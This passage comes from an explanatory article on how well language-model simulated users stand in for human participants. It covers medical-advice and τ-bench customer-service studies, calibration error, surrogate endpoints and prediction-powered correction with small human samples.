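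The simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line predicting people's accuracy on a scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario on which simulated patients did ten points better was also one on which people did ten points better. The slopes, with 95% margins of error, were:

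| Model giving advice | Course of action | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins of error are wide because each slope is based on only ten scenarios. They are consistent with a modest relationship, but all of them exclude a slope of 1.

One likely reason is that the simulated patients barely differed from one another. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. People given the same scenario disagreed much more. Running more simulated conversations wouldn't fix this. The published margin of 5.6 points on the 57.3% is calculated as if the 300 conversations were independent. The uncertainty for a new set of scenarios would be far larger, because ten nearly identical conversations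 give little more information than one.

### Role-played symptoms and older models

Bean and colleagues' participants weren't ill and worked from a written description. This may have helped them, since the description gave them all the symptoms. It may also have made the task harder, since they had no pain of their own to check when responding to the model's questions, and less reason to care about the answer. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

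*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied people with real symptoms. From June 2025 to April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a system built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation. The other four drew out more information before giving a final diagnosis, and all four were more accurate than the user-led version, by about 28% on average. So people with real symptoms also leave things out, and a model can recover some of the missing information by asking.

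But accuracy here meant that the model's five most likely diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant. Breda and colleagues didn't score what the participant concluded from the model's list, so their results can't show whether people with real symptoms overlook correct suggestions as often as the role-players did.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Better medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much, because the old models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Newer models might do better by asking more questions and offering fewer wrong suggestions. No one seems to have directly replicated the study with newer models, so the size of the gap today is unknown. A newer model might also play a more realistic patient, or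 it might rely more on its own medical knowledge, like the simulated students who re-solve the problem.

### Changing only the model that plays the customer

The other two studies use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes shop orders or flight bookings in a database. The customer follows a written instruction, such as to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches. Software then checks whether the database is in the required state and whether the agent gave the required information.

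Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success over three runs was:

| Simulated customer | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so it probably isn't just variation between runs. A developer who switched from one to the other could report an improvement of nearly 9 points without changing the agent.

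Comparisons may be more stable than success rates. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares agents working alone with agents that can involve a user, and its robustness test used four simulated users on 60 tasks. Involving the user improved the results with all four, although the size of the improvement varied. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one simulator, but all four could still differ from people in the same way.

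### Calibration error

Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer, with GPT-4o still as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks at each number of successes from zero to five, for a total of 18. The average simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is therefore 50%. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which should be compared with that 50%, not with the 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of tasks.

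A gap of 4.8 points looks small, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Calibration error prevents this by comparing success within groups of tasks. Let *h*ᵢ be the success rate with people on group *i*, *s*ᵢ the rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ the group's share of the human attempts. Then

calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|.

The tasks are grouped by the agent's success rate with the simulated customer, which gives six levels. On the tasks the agent always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants, a gap of 30.8 points. On the tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants, a gap of 21 points. The calibration error over all six levels was 15.1 points.

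If all six levels have about equal weight, the gaps at the other four average roughly 10 points, and people must have done worse than the simulation at each of them for the overall rate to be 45.2%. So the simulation underestimated people only on the tasks where it had never succeeded, and overestimated them on the rest.

Calibration error can also miss mistakes because errors within a group can still cancel out, so a simulator that is wrong about every task can score well.

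### How much of the error comes from sorting

Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rate. Regression to the mean then creates some calibration error by itself. A task with five failures in five runs has usually had some bad luck, so its success rate will tend to be higher in new runs, whether a person or a simulator plays the customer. The rate will likewise tend to drop for tasks with five successes.

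The paper doesn't estimate this effect, so the figures below are a separate calculation. They assume a perfect simulator, meaning that each task has the same chance of success with it as with people. If all underlying success rates from 0 to 100% are equally common, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected success rate of (*k* + 1)/7 in new attempts.

| Successes in the five runs | Simulated rate | Expected rate with people |
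|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The average gap in this table is 8.6 points, even though the simulator is perfect. With only three tasks at each level, chance differences between tasks raise the expected calibration error to about 11 points. If most tasks are either very easy or very hard, the error is closer to 9 points.

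The sorting could therefore account for a large part of the reported 15.1 points, though probably not all of it. At the lowest level, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, while regression to the mean predicts 14%. At the 60% level, they succeeded 39.0% of the time, well below the predicted 57%. But each comparison rests on three tasks, so neither is strong evidence.

The researchers' follow-up shows how noisy the sorting is. They told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, and 11 moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that the results are sensitive to the prompt, but by the same calculation as above, chance alone would move 10 or 11 tasks even with the same prompt.

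In another test, giving the simulated customer a name and a city from one of the participants' countries reduced calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and increased it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. Each of these tests involved new runs and a new sorting, so these changes may be noise too.

The remedy is to sort the tasks with one set of runs and measure simulated success with another, as for a baseline run on programs chosen for their difficulty.

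### Differences between groups of users

Seshadri and colleagues recruited two groups in the US, White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows the agent's success rate and the calibration error in points.

| Age | Standard American English: success | Calibration error | African American Vernacular English: success | Calibration error |
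|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 11.7 | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because both groups did the same tasks and the success rates with people don't depend on the simulation. The lowest figure, 33.4%, comes from a group of only 22 people, while the other groups had about 40 each.

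The difference in calibration error partly reflects the difference in success rates. The researchers compared both groups with a single set of simulated results that averages 50%. A group with 39.4% success must therefore have a calibration error of at least about 10.6 points, however its successes are spread over the tasks, while a group with 50.6% could have an error close to zero. The figures show that the simulated results are a better guide to what speakers of Standard American English will experience, not that the simulated customer talks like them. With this sorting, even a perfect simulator might have had an error within a point or two of the 11.7 points measured for that group.

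The cause of the gap in success is less clear. All the White participants spoke one dialect and all the Black participants the other, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. One clue from the transcripts is that the agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English.

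The researchers also recruited participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Success rates in these countries ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically reliable. Calibration error was between 15.6 and 18.9 points, compared with 13.0 for Standard American English speakers in the same age group.

In a hint test, an average over one simulated student can therefore hide the fact that a hint works for some readers and fails for others. Telling the model to play a different kind of reader doesn't reliably fix this, because adding names and cities gave mixed results.

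### An easier customer

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger study with a stronger agent, GPT-5.2, and included flight bookings as well as shop orders. Three different people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It succeeded less often than with people when the simulator was one of four models specially trained to imitate people or simulate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

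The simulated customers were more cooperative than real people and gave more information at once. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave further details only when the agent asked again, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered all three points in full sentences, saying it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People included a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%.

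The simulated users also reacted less strongly to mistakes than people did, which gives the agent fewer chances to fail. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking, the person answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to go ahead and add bags to another one.

Zhou and colleagues also had models rate conversations that people had rated, and the models' ratings were too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for resemblance to a human and 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

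### How the User-Sim Index works

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of its six parts compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for and express clarification, and how they react to errors. Each part averages several simple measures, such as the share of messages with a polite expression. If the simulator's value is *M* and people's value is *H*, the score for one measure is

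100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For politeness, GPT-4o has *M* = 49.0 and *H* = 15.3, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The fifth part is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's and people's survey answers, as a percentage of the scale. The index is the unweighted average of all six parts.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
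|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, well below the 92.7 for people. Comparing groups of people shows what score to expect from the best possible simulator. Even this comparison has some calibration error, because two groups of people differ by chance.

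The index's main weakness for testing whether help works is that calibration error makes up only a sixth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores, but its calibration error is as low as that between people. GPT-5.1 ranks near the top with twice that error. None of the five simulators with the lowest calibration error is among the five with the highest index scores, although many of the differences in calibration error are small enough to be due to chance.

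*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and found a similar split. The order of simulation methods depends on whether they are ranked by how human they seem or by how well they reproduce the agent's successes and failures with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

The behavioural parts have problems too. They compare averages, so 100 identical simulated customers can get full marks if they match the average person. The formula also uses ratios, so the same difference lowers the score more when the behaviour is rare. A simulator that does something in 2% of messages when people do it in 1% scores 67, while 51% against 50% scores 99. The measures also rely on word lists and patterns, so "instead" counts as a change of strategy even if the customer only wants a red suitcase instead of a blue one. The measures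 of error reaction cover all the customer's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

Changing the prompt to raise the index can lower it instead. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the model became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

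*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a more systematic approach, in which a program searches for personas that resemble the customers in Zhou and colleagues' human conversations. Annotators judged the resulting simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time. But the program guided its search with the same kinds of word counts that the index uses, so a high score on those counts is no longer independent evidence of realism. Kantharuban and Mueller make the same point about a related measure in their own comparison.

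### Why the two customer-service studies seem to disagree

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users sometimes overstate and sometimes understate the agent's success, while Zhou and colleagues found that simulation makes the test easier overall. These results are compatible, because the agent in Seshadri and colleagues' study also did slightly worse with people on average. Simulation understated its success only on the tasks it always failed with simulated users, and the researchers had deliberately made those a sixth of the sample.

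The full benchmark probably has a smaller share of such tasks, since GPT-4o succeeded with a simulated customer on 67.8% of the retail tasks rather than 50%. If only 5% of tasks were at the lowest level and the rest were spread evenly over the other five, the same gaps at each level would make the simulation overestimate success by about 10 points, compared with 4.8 in the balanced sample. This is close to the gaps of up to 14 points that Zhou and colleagues found.

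The larger gap that Zhou and colleagues found is more likely to come from the different agent, tasks and simulators than from the mix of participants, which should have made it smaller. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, speakers of Standard American English had almost the same average success rate as the simulated users, so the whole shortfall came from the other group. That group made up about half of the US sample, whereas only 12% of Zhou and colleagues' participants were Black.

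Calibration error also depends on how the tasks are sorted. GPT-4o's error was 15.1 points in one study and 9.6 in the study by Zhou and colleagues, only slightly above the 8.1 points between groups of people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by average success across all the simulators, so one simulator's lucky runs had little influence on the grouping. This removes most of the regression to the mean. The agents and tasks also differed between the studies, so the sorting may not account for the whole difference in error.

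In both studies, the people were playing a part, which may have made them less successful than real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of these people had presumably misread or forgotten part of the instructions. Real customers can be unclear about what they want, but they don't have to remember instructions. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to filter out conversations in which people had played the part badly. The filter may also have removed some realistic behaviour, since it rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations in a check.

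Role-players also can't give up on the purchase. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that τ-bench's simulated customer has to pursue its assigned goal to the end. Zhou and colleagues' participants also had assigned goals, so comparing them with the simulated customer can't show how often real customers would lose interest.

Fixed scoring can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues' participants said that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench marked as failures were successful, and that a third of those it marked as successes were failures or only partly successful. A simulator could therefore reproduce the benchmark's success rate exactly and still be a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted.

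A developer often wants to know which of two assistants is better, but these studies provide little evidence on whether simulated users can show that. People used only one agent in each of the customer-service studies. Bean and colleagues' participants used three models but chose the right course of action about equally often with all of them, so there was hardly any ranking for the simulated patients to reproduce.

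## Using a small human sample to decide what the simulation can replace

A developer choosing between two hint writers only needs the simulation to put them in the right order. Deciding whether the better one justifies a higher price also takes the size of the difference, and telling a school how many of its students will finish an exercise takes the success rate itself. Ranking, effect size and level are separate claims, and a simulation can support one and fail on the others. This made-up example has three versions of a hint:

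| | Version A | Version B | Version C | What the simulation gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 45% | 55% | |
| Simulation 1 | 85% | 86% | 87% | Ranking |
| Simulation 2 | 65% | 70% | 80% | Ranking and effect size |
| Simulation 3 | 50% | 45% | 45% | Only the average level |

If a simulation got the level exactly right for every version, it would also get the effect sizes and the ranking right. But errors of just 5 points in opposite directions on two versions can reverse a real difference of 8 points between them.

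### Right order, wrong sizes

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, checked all three claims against an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In it, 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, then decided whether to rely on that answer or look the question up themselves. The agent specialised in one of five subjects, and its wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. The experiment therefore gives 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and certainty level.

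Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to open-weight models, with openings that ranged from "I'm certain it's" to "I'm not sure it's". In their main test, each model chose between the letters A and B, one meaning "rely" and the other "look it up". They recorded the probability the model gave to "rely", averaged over both ways of assigning the letters. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

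| | Rank correlation with people | Average error in level | Average error in differences between subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.40 | 43.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.88 | 35.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.87 | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small | 0.84 | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | 0.94 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Two samples of 50 people (expected) | – | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Qwen 72B's reliance rates could differ widely from people's, despite a rank correlation of 0.87. When the agent sounded certain about a law question, people relied on it 83.3% of the time and Qwen 72B only 1.8%. With the same wording, people relied on maths answers 6.8 percentage points more often than on law answers, while the gap for Qwen 72B was 53.4 points.

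The correlation is high because the wording affected people's reliance far more than the subject did. Their reliance fell by 77 points on average from the most to the least certain wording, while no two subjects differed by more than about 10 points at the same level of certainty. A model that relies more on "I'm certain" than on "I'm not sure" will therefore get most of the order right. The rule in the second-last row predicts people's average reliance for each wording, whatever the subject, and reaches 0.94. Nobody could use this rule in advance, because it needs the human results, but it shows that a correlation of 0.87 is little evidence that a model ranks the subjects correctly.

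The ranking was poor on the subjects alone. Only eight of the 30 comparisons between subjects had a reliable direction in the human data. Qwen 72B got five of them right and Mistral Small four. Qwen 7B got seven, despite having by far the worst rank correlation. All eight compare maths or algebra with a humanities subject, so a general preference for maths is enough to get them right. Of the 120 possible arrangements of the five subject labels, 12 score at least as well as Qwen 7B.

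All four models estimated the differences between subjects less accurately than simply assuming there were none. However, the human data are a weak test of this. Two samples of 50 people would be expected to disagree by 3.5 points, and assuming no differences gave an error of only 4.6 points, so even an excellent simulator could hardly have done much better. The effect of the wording was much larger, and noise can't explain the errors there. Mistral Small's reliance fell by 32 points from strong to weak certainty, compared with 77 points for people.

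Changing the prompt can improve one kind of accuracy and reduce another. In a separate test with sampled answers, Wang and Hu gave the models varied personas, such as people who do or don't usually check answers. For Phi 3.5 mini, a small model from Microsoft, the error in level fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but the error in differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

The replication isn't exact. Rel-A.I. published neither the participants' individual choices nor which wording went with which question. Wang and Hu reconstructed the assignments for the sampled answers and, in the letter test, paired every question with all three wordings. The 3.5-point figure assumes that decisions were independent, although each person made many. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and today's leading models might do better. The task also measured reliance on an answer rather than success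 with a hint. So the study is better evidence of what a rank correlation can hide than of how well a current model would simulate students.

Larger collections of experiments also show that simulations predict the ranking of effects better than their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants in behavioural research with language models. Simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of about 0.85 in one collection and 0.5 in another, but the simulated effects were too large in both. In the biggest comparison, of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. A developer who tests many small changes to a hint on such a simulator would see improvements from almost all of them,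 even where real users would show none.

### A correlated measure can point the wrong way

Medical researchers have long used proxies of this kind, called surrogate endpoints. These are outcomes, such as cholesterol, that they can measure sooner or more cheaply than the outcome that matters to patients, such as heart disease. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes how relying on cholesterol went wrong with hormone therapy after menopause. The therapy lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors expected it to protect the heart. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with cardiac death, but raised the risk of cardiac death.

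In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that rules this out. Patients with the same result on the surrogate must have the same chance of each true outcome, whichever treatment they received. For hints, this means that among tasks with the same simulated result, people must succeed equally often whichever version of the hint they get. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list two further requirements: the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and a treatment that affects the surrogate must also affect the true outcome.

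The following made-up numbers violate Prentice's condition. Each version of the hint is used on 100 tasks.

| | Hint A | Hint B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user succeeds | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| People succeed where the simulated user does | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| People succeed where the simulated user fails | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| People succeed overall | 50% | 40% |

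With either hint, people do much better on the tasks that the simulated user completes than on those it fails. The correlation between simulated and human success is 0.60 for hint A and 0.41 for hint B. Yet switching from A to B raises simulated success by 30 points and lowers human success by 10. This could happen if hint B used a technical term that the model can process but most students don't know. If Prentice's condition had held, people would have succeeded at the same rates with hint B as with hint A, 80% on tasks the simulated user completes and 20% on tasks it fails, and hint B would have raised human success to 68%.

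Such a reversal can happen even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose that with hint A, people score the same as the simulated user on every task, and with hint B, they score half as much. The correlation is 1 with each hint. But if switching from A to B raises the average simulated score from 50 to 80, the average human score falls from 50 to 40.

Cancer researchers therefore check a surrogate at two levels, as Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. At the level of individual patients, they ask whether those who do well on the surrogate also do well later. At the level of trials, they ask whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the final outcome more. One analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients used as its surrogate whether any cancer was detectable after drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no detectable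 cancer had 0.44 times the risk of relapse and similar events compared with the other patients, but a treatment's effect on the surrogate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. Another analysis looked at trials of drugs given after surgery for one type of breast cancer, and used the time patients lived without the disease returning as a surrogate for how long they lived. In those trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate explained 85% of the variation in its effect on how long patients lived.

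The equivalent of a trial here is a comparison of two versions of the feedback, run with both people and simulated users. Testing one version with a thousand people can show that people and simulated users find the same tasks difficult, but a developer needs several comparisons to show that changes which help simulated users also help people.

A surrogate that has passed this check can still stop working. In advanced bowel cancer trials from a period with few later treatments, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease worsened explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a more recent analysis, when patients had more options afterwards, it explained 46%. A simulation validated on one-sentence hints may likewise fail on worked examples, or after the developer replaces the model that simulates the student.

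### Correcting the simulation with 100 people

A surrogate is risky largely because researchers use it when they have no results for the true outcome. If they have the true outcome for some participants, they can use the surrogate for the rest and correct its errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that does this with a model's predictions. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) shows that this method has the same mathematical structure as older methods for partly observed surrogate outcomes.

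For an average success rate, the calculation is

corrected estimate = simulated success on all tasks + (human success − simulated success on the matched tasks).

Suppose a developer has a large pool of faulty student programs, each with a hint, and a simulated user repairs 80% of them over many runs. The developer picks 100 programs at random, and one person attempts each. People repair 55 of these, and the simulated user repairs 78. The simulation therefore overestimates the repair rate by 23 percentage points on these programs, so the corrected estimate of the human repair rate for the whole pool is 80 − 23 = 57%.

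The simulated user did 2 points worse on the 100 programs than on the whole pool, which suggests that they are slightly harder. The correction raises the result from 55% to 57% on the assumption that the gap is the same for people.

On average, the correction removes the simulation's bias, whether constant or varying, so the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. But the matched programs must be a random sample of the pool. A sample chosen for its simulated success, like Seshadri and colleagues' 18 retail tasks, would need reweighting first. The developer also must not have tuned the simulator on these 100 human results, because its error would then be smaller on the matched programs than on the others.

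### When the correction is worth making

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If people and the simulated user find different programs difficult, the 2-point adjustment in the example only adds noise.

Let σ_H and σ_S be the standard deviations of human and simulated success on single attempts, and let ρ be the correlation between them across the matched programs. With *n* people and so many simulated runs that their average is practically exact, the squared standard errors are

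- human data alone: σ_H²/*n*
- plain correction: (σ_H² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Hσ_S)/*n*

The plain correction is more precise only if the correlation ρ is greater than σ_S/(2σ_H). An outcome with success rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.497 for the people and 0.414 for the simulated user on the matched programs. Therefore, ρ must exceed 0.414/(2 × 0.497), or about 0.42.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduce this problem by giving the adjustment a weight λ:

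weighted estimate = human success + λ × (simulated success on all tasks − simulated success on the matched tasks).

A weight of 0 leaves out the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The best weight is ρσ_H/σ_S, which reduces the squared standard error to σ_H²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. At a correlation of 0.3, the weight is 0.36 and the estimate is 55 + 0.36 × 2 = 55.7%.

The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for the made-up example. The last column shows how many people would be needed for the same precision without simulation.

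| Correlation | Human data alone | Plain correction | Best weight | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 110 |
| 0.42 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 121 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 133 |
| 0.59 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 153 |

A correlation of 0.3 means that the person and the simulated user both succeed on about 49 of the 100 programs, compared with 43 if their results were unrelated. At these success rates, the highest possible correlation is 0.59, which would require people to succeed only on programs that the simulated user also repairs. Even then, 100 people plus the simulation would be only about as informative as 153 people alone. Averaging several simulated runs on each program can raise the correlation by removing some of the model's randomness, but it can't make the same programs difficult for the model as for people.

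Actual gains in behavioural research have been about this small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. The gain was at most 14% in two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as the reference. By the formula above, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

The table also assumes that the developer knows the best weight, but in practice the developer has to estimate it from the same small human sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed outcomes, the weighted estimate then beats the human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.10 with 100 people and 0.24 with 20. Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the margin of error can also make the margin too narrow. Splitting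 the sample in half and using each half to set the weight for the other avoids this, but raises the required correlation to 0.14 with 100 people and 0.35 with 20. The thresholds are somewhat different for pass-or-fail outcomes, but a very small human sample is still a poor basis for choosing the weight.

At a correlation of 0.3, the correction reduces the number of participants the developer needs by about ten. Moraru and colleagues paid roughly £4 per participant, so the saving would be about £40, which hardly justifies the extra analysis. The correction could be worthwhile if the participants were doctors, or if each session took an afternoon.

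Comparing two versions takes many more people than estimating one success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65%, a developer needs about 370 people for each version. With the best weight and a correlation of 0.3, the number falls to about 340. So a sample of 100 people is enough to show that a simulation overestimates the success rate by 23 points, but it usually can't show which of two similar hints is better.

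### Too little variety and distorted groups

Like Bean and colleagues' simulated patients, simulated survey respondents often vary less than real people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared the spread of simulated and human answers in social science studies. In one dataset, the typical standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.49 times that of the human answers, and for 28 outcomes the model gave the same answer every time.

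A developer who plans a human study from simulated data will recruit too few people if the simulated users vary less than real ones. The number of people needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so if the simulated standard deviation is half the real one, the developer will recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026) compared what 120 simulated professionals and 604 real ones would call a certain kind of design work. "UX" was the most common term in both groups, but 84% of the simulated respondents used a UX-related term, compared with about 70% of the people, and the simulated answers included far fewer alternatives. Researchers could have relied on the simulation to find the most common name, but they would have missed most of the less common ones.

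Simulated groups can also differ from each other much more than real groups do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models play people with given demographic traits and answer questions from a US survey and an international one. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Too little variety within each group accounts for only part of this, since halving the real spread within groups while keeping the real gaps between them would raise the figure to only about 6%. The simulated gaps must therefore also have been too large, and across the questions they were two to four times their real size.

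A team that used the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest attitude would have chosen the wrong group in at least half of the cases. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Yet most models matched the overall population reasonably well when the researchers asked them for the whole distribution of answers, so good overall agreement is not evidence that the simulated answers for each group are right.

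There is no standard adjustment for this, because other studies found the opposite distortion. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that demographic groups that differed substantially in human data often produced very similar simulated answers. The studies used different questions and measures, so a developer can't assume either that simulated groups are too far apart or that they are too close together. All of this evidence comes from surveys, so finding out whether simulated students exaggerate the gap between groups such as beginners and experienced programmers would require separate data.

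A sample of 100 people is too small to estimate each group's success rate well. With five groups of 20, each estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. Applying the overall correction of −23 points to every group doesn't help either, since the simulation might overestimate one group's success rate by 10 points and another's by 36.

### The least evidence for each claim

Screening requires less accuracy from a simulation than other uses do. A developer with ten versions of a hint can use simulated users to pick two, then run a study with people to choose between them. If the simulation ranks the versions poorly, the developer may lose a good one, but won't release a bad one based on the simulation alone. To check whether the screening works, the developer can add one low-ranked version to the human study.

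Replacing the human comparison altogether requires a record of past comparisons. If the simulation has picked the right version five times out of five, its true accuracy could be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten raises that limit to 74%. The comparisons have to be independent, unlike the 30 in Wang and Hu's study, which reuse the same 15 rates. Each also needs enough people to show which version was better. The model shouldn't have seen the results in training, but researchers rarely check for this. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants found only one that tested the models on new scenarios.

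| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| These versions are worth testing on people first | A few past comparisons in which the simulation's favourites did better than average with people | A high simulated success rate |
| Version B helps people more than version A | A randomised comparison with people, or a long record of correct predictions for similar versions | A high correlation across tasks within one version |
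| B is better by about this much | Human results for both versions, or past comparisons in which simulated differences predicted human ones with an error small enough for the decision | A correct ranking |
| This share of people will succeed with B | Human results on a random sample of the tasks, with or without a correction | Agreement on other tasks or with another version |
| The result holds for each group of users | A large enough human sample from each group | A corrected overall average |
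| The result holds for a new kind of feedback or a new simulator | A new comparison with people | Validation of the old kind or the old simulator |

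## Checking whether people learn or only finish the exercise

Before testing hints on students, a developer has to decide what counts as a good result. Experts may judge the hint correct, or the student may find it helpful, solve the exercise, or later do better alone. A hint can achieve one of these outcomes without the others.

Testing a hint or explanation on a simulated student provides evidence about whether it helps solve the exercise. It also provides some evidence about whether an explanation is correct, because wrong explanations tend to lower the simulated student's success rate. It provides little evidence about whether students find a hint helpful. A model that rates a hint is predicting what students would think of it, and Furuhashi and colleagues found that such predictions barely matched individual students' ratings. If the simulated student keeps nothing from one exercise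 to the next, the test provides no evidence about learning.

### Why students dislike hints that experts approve

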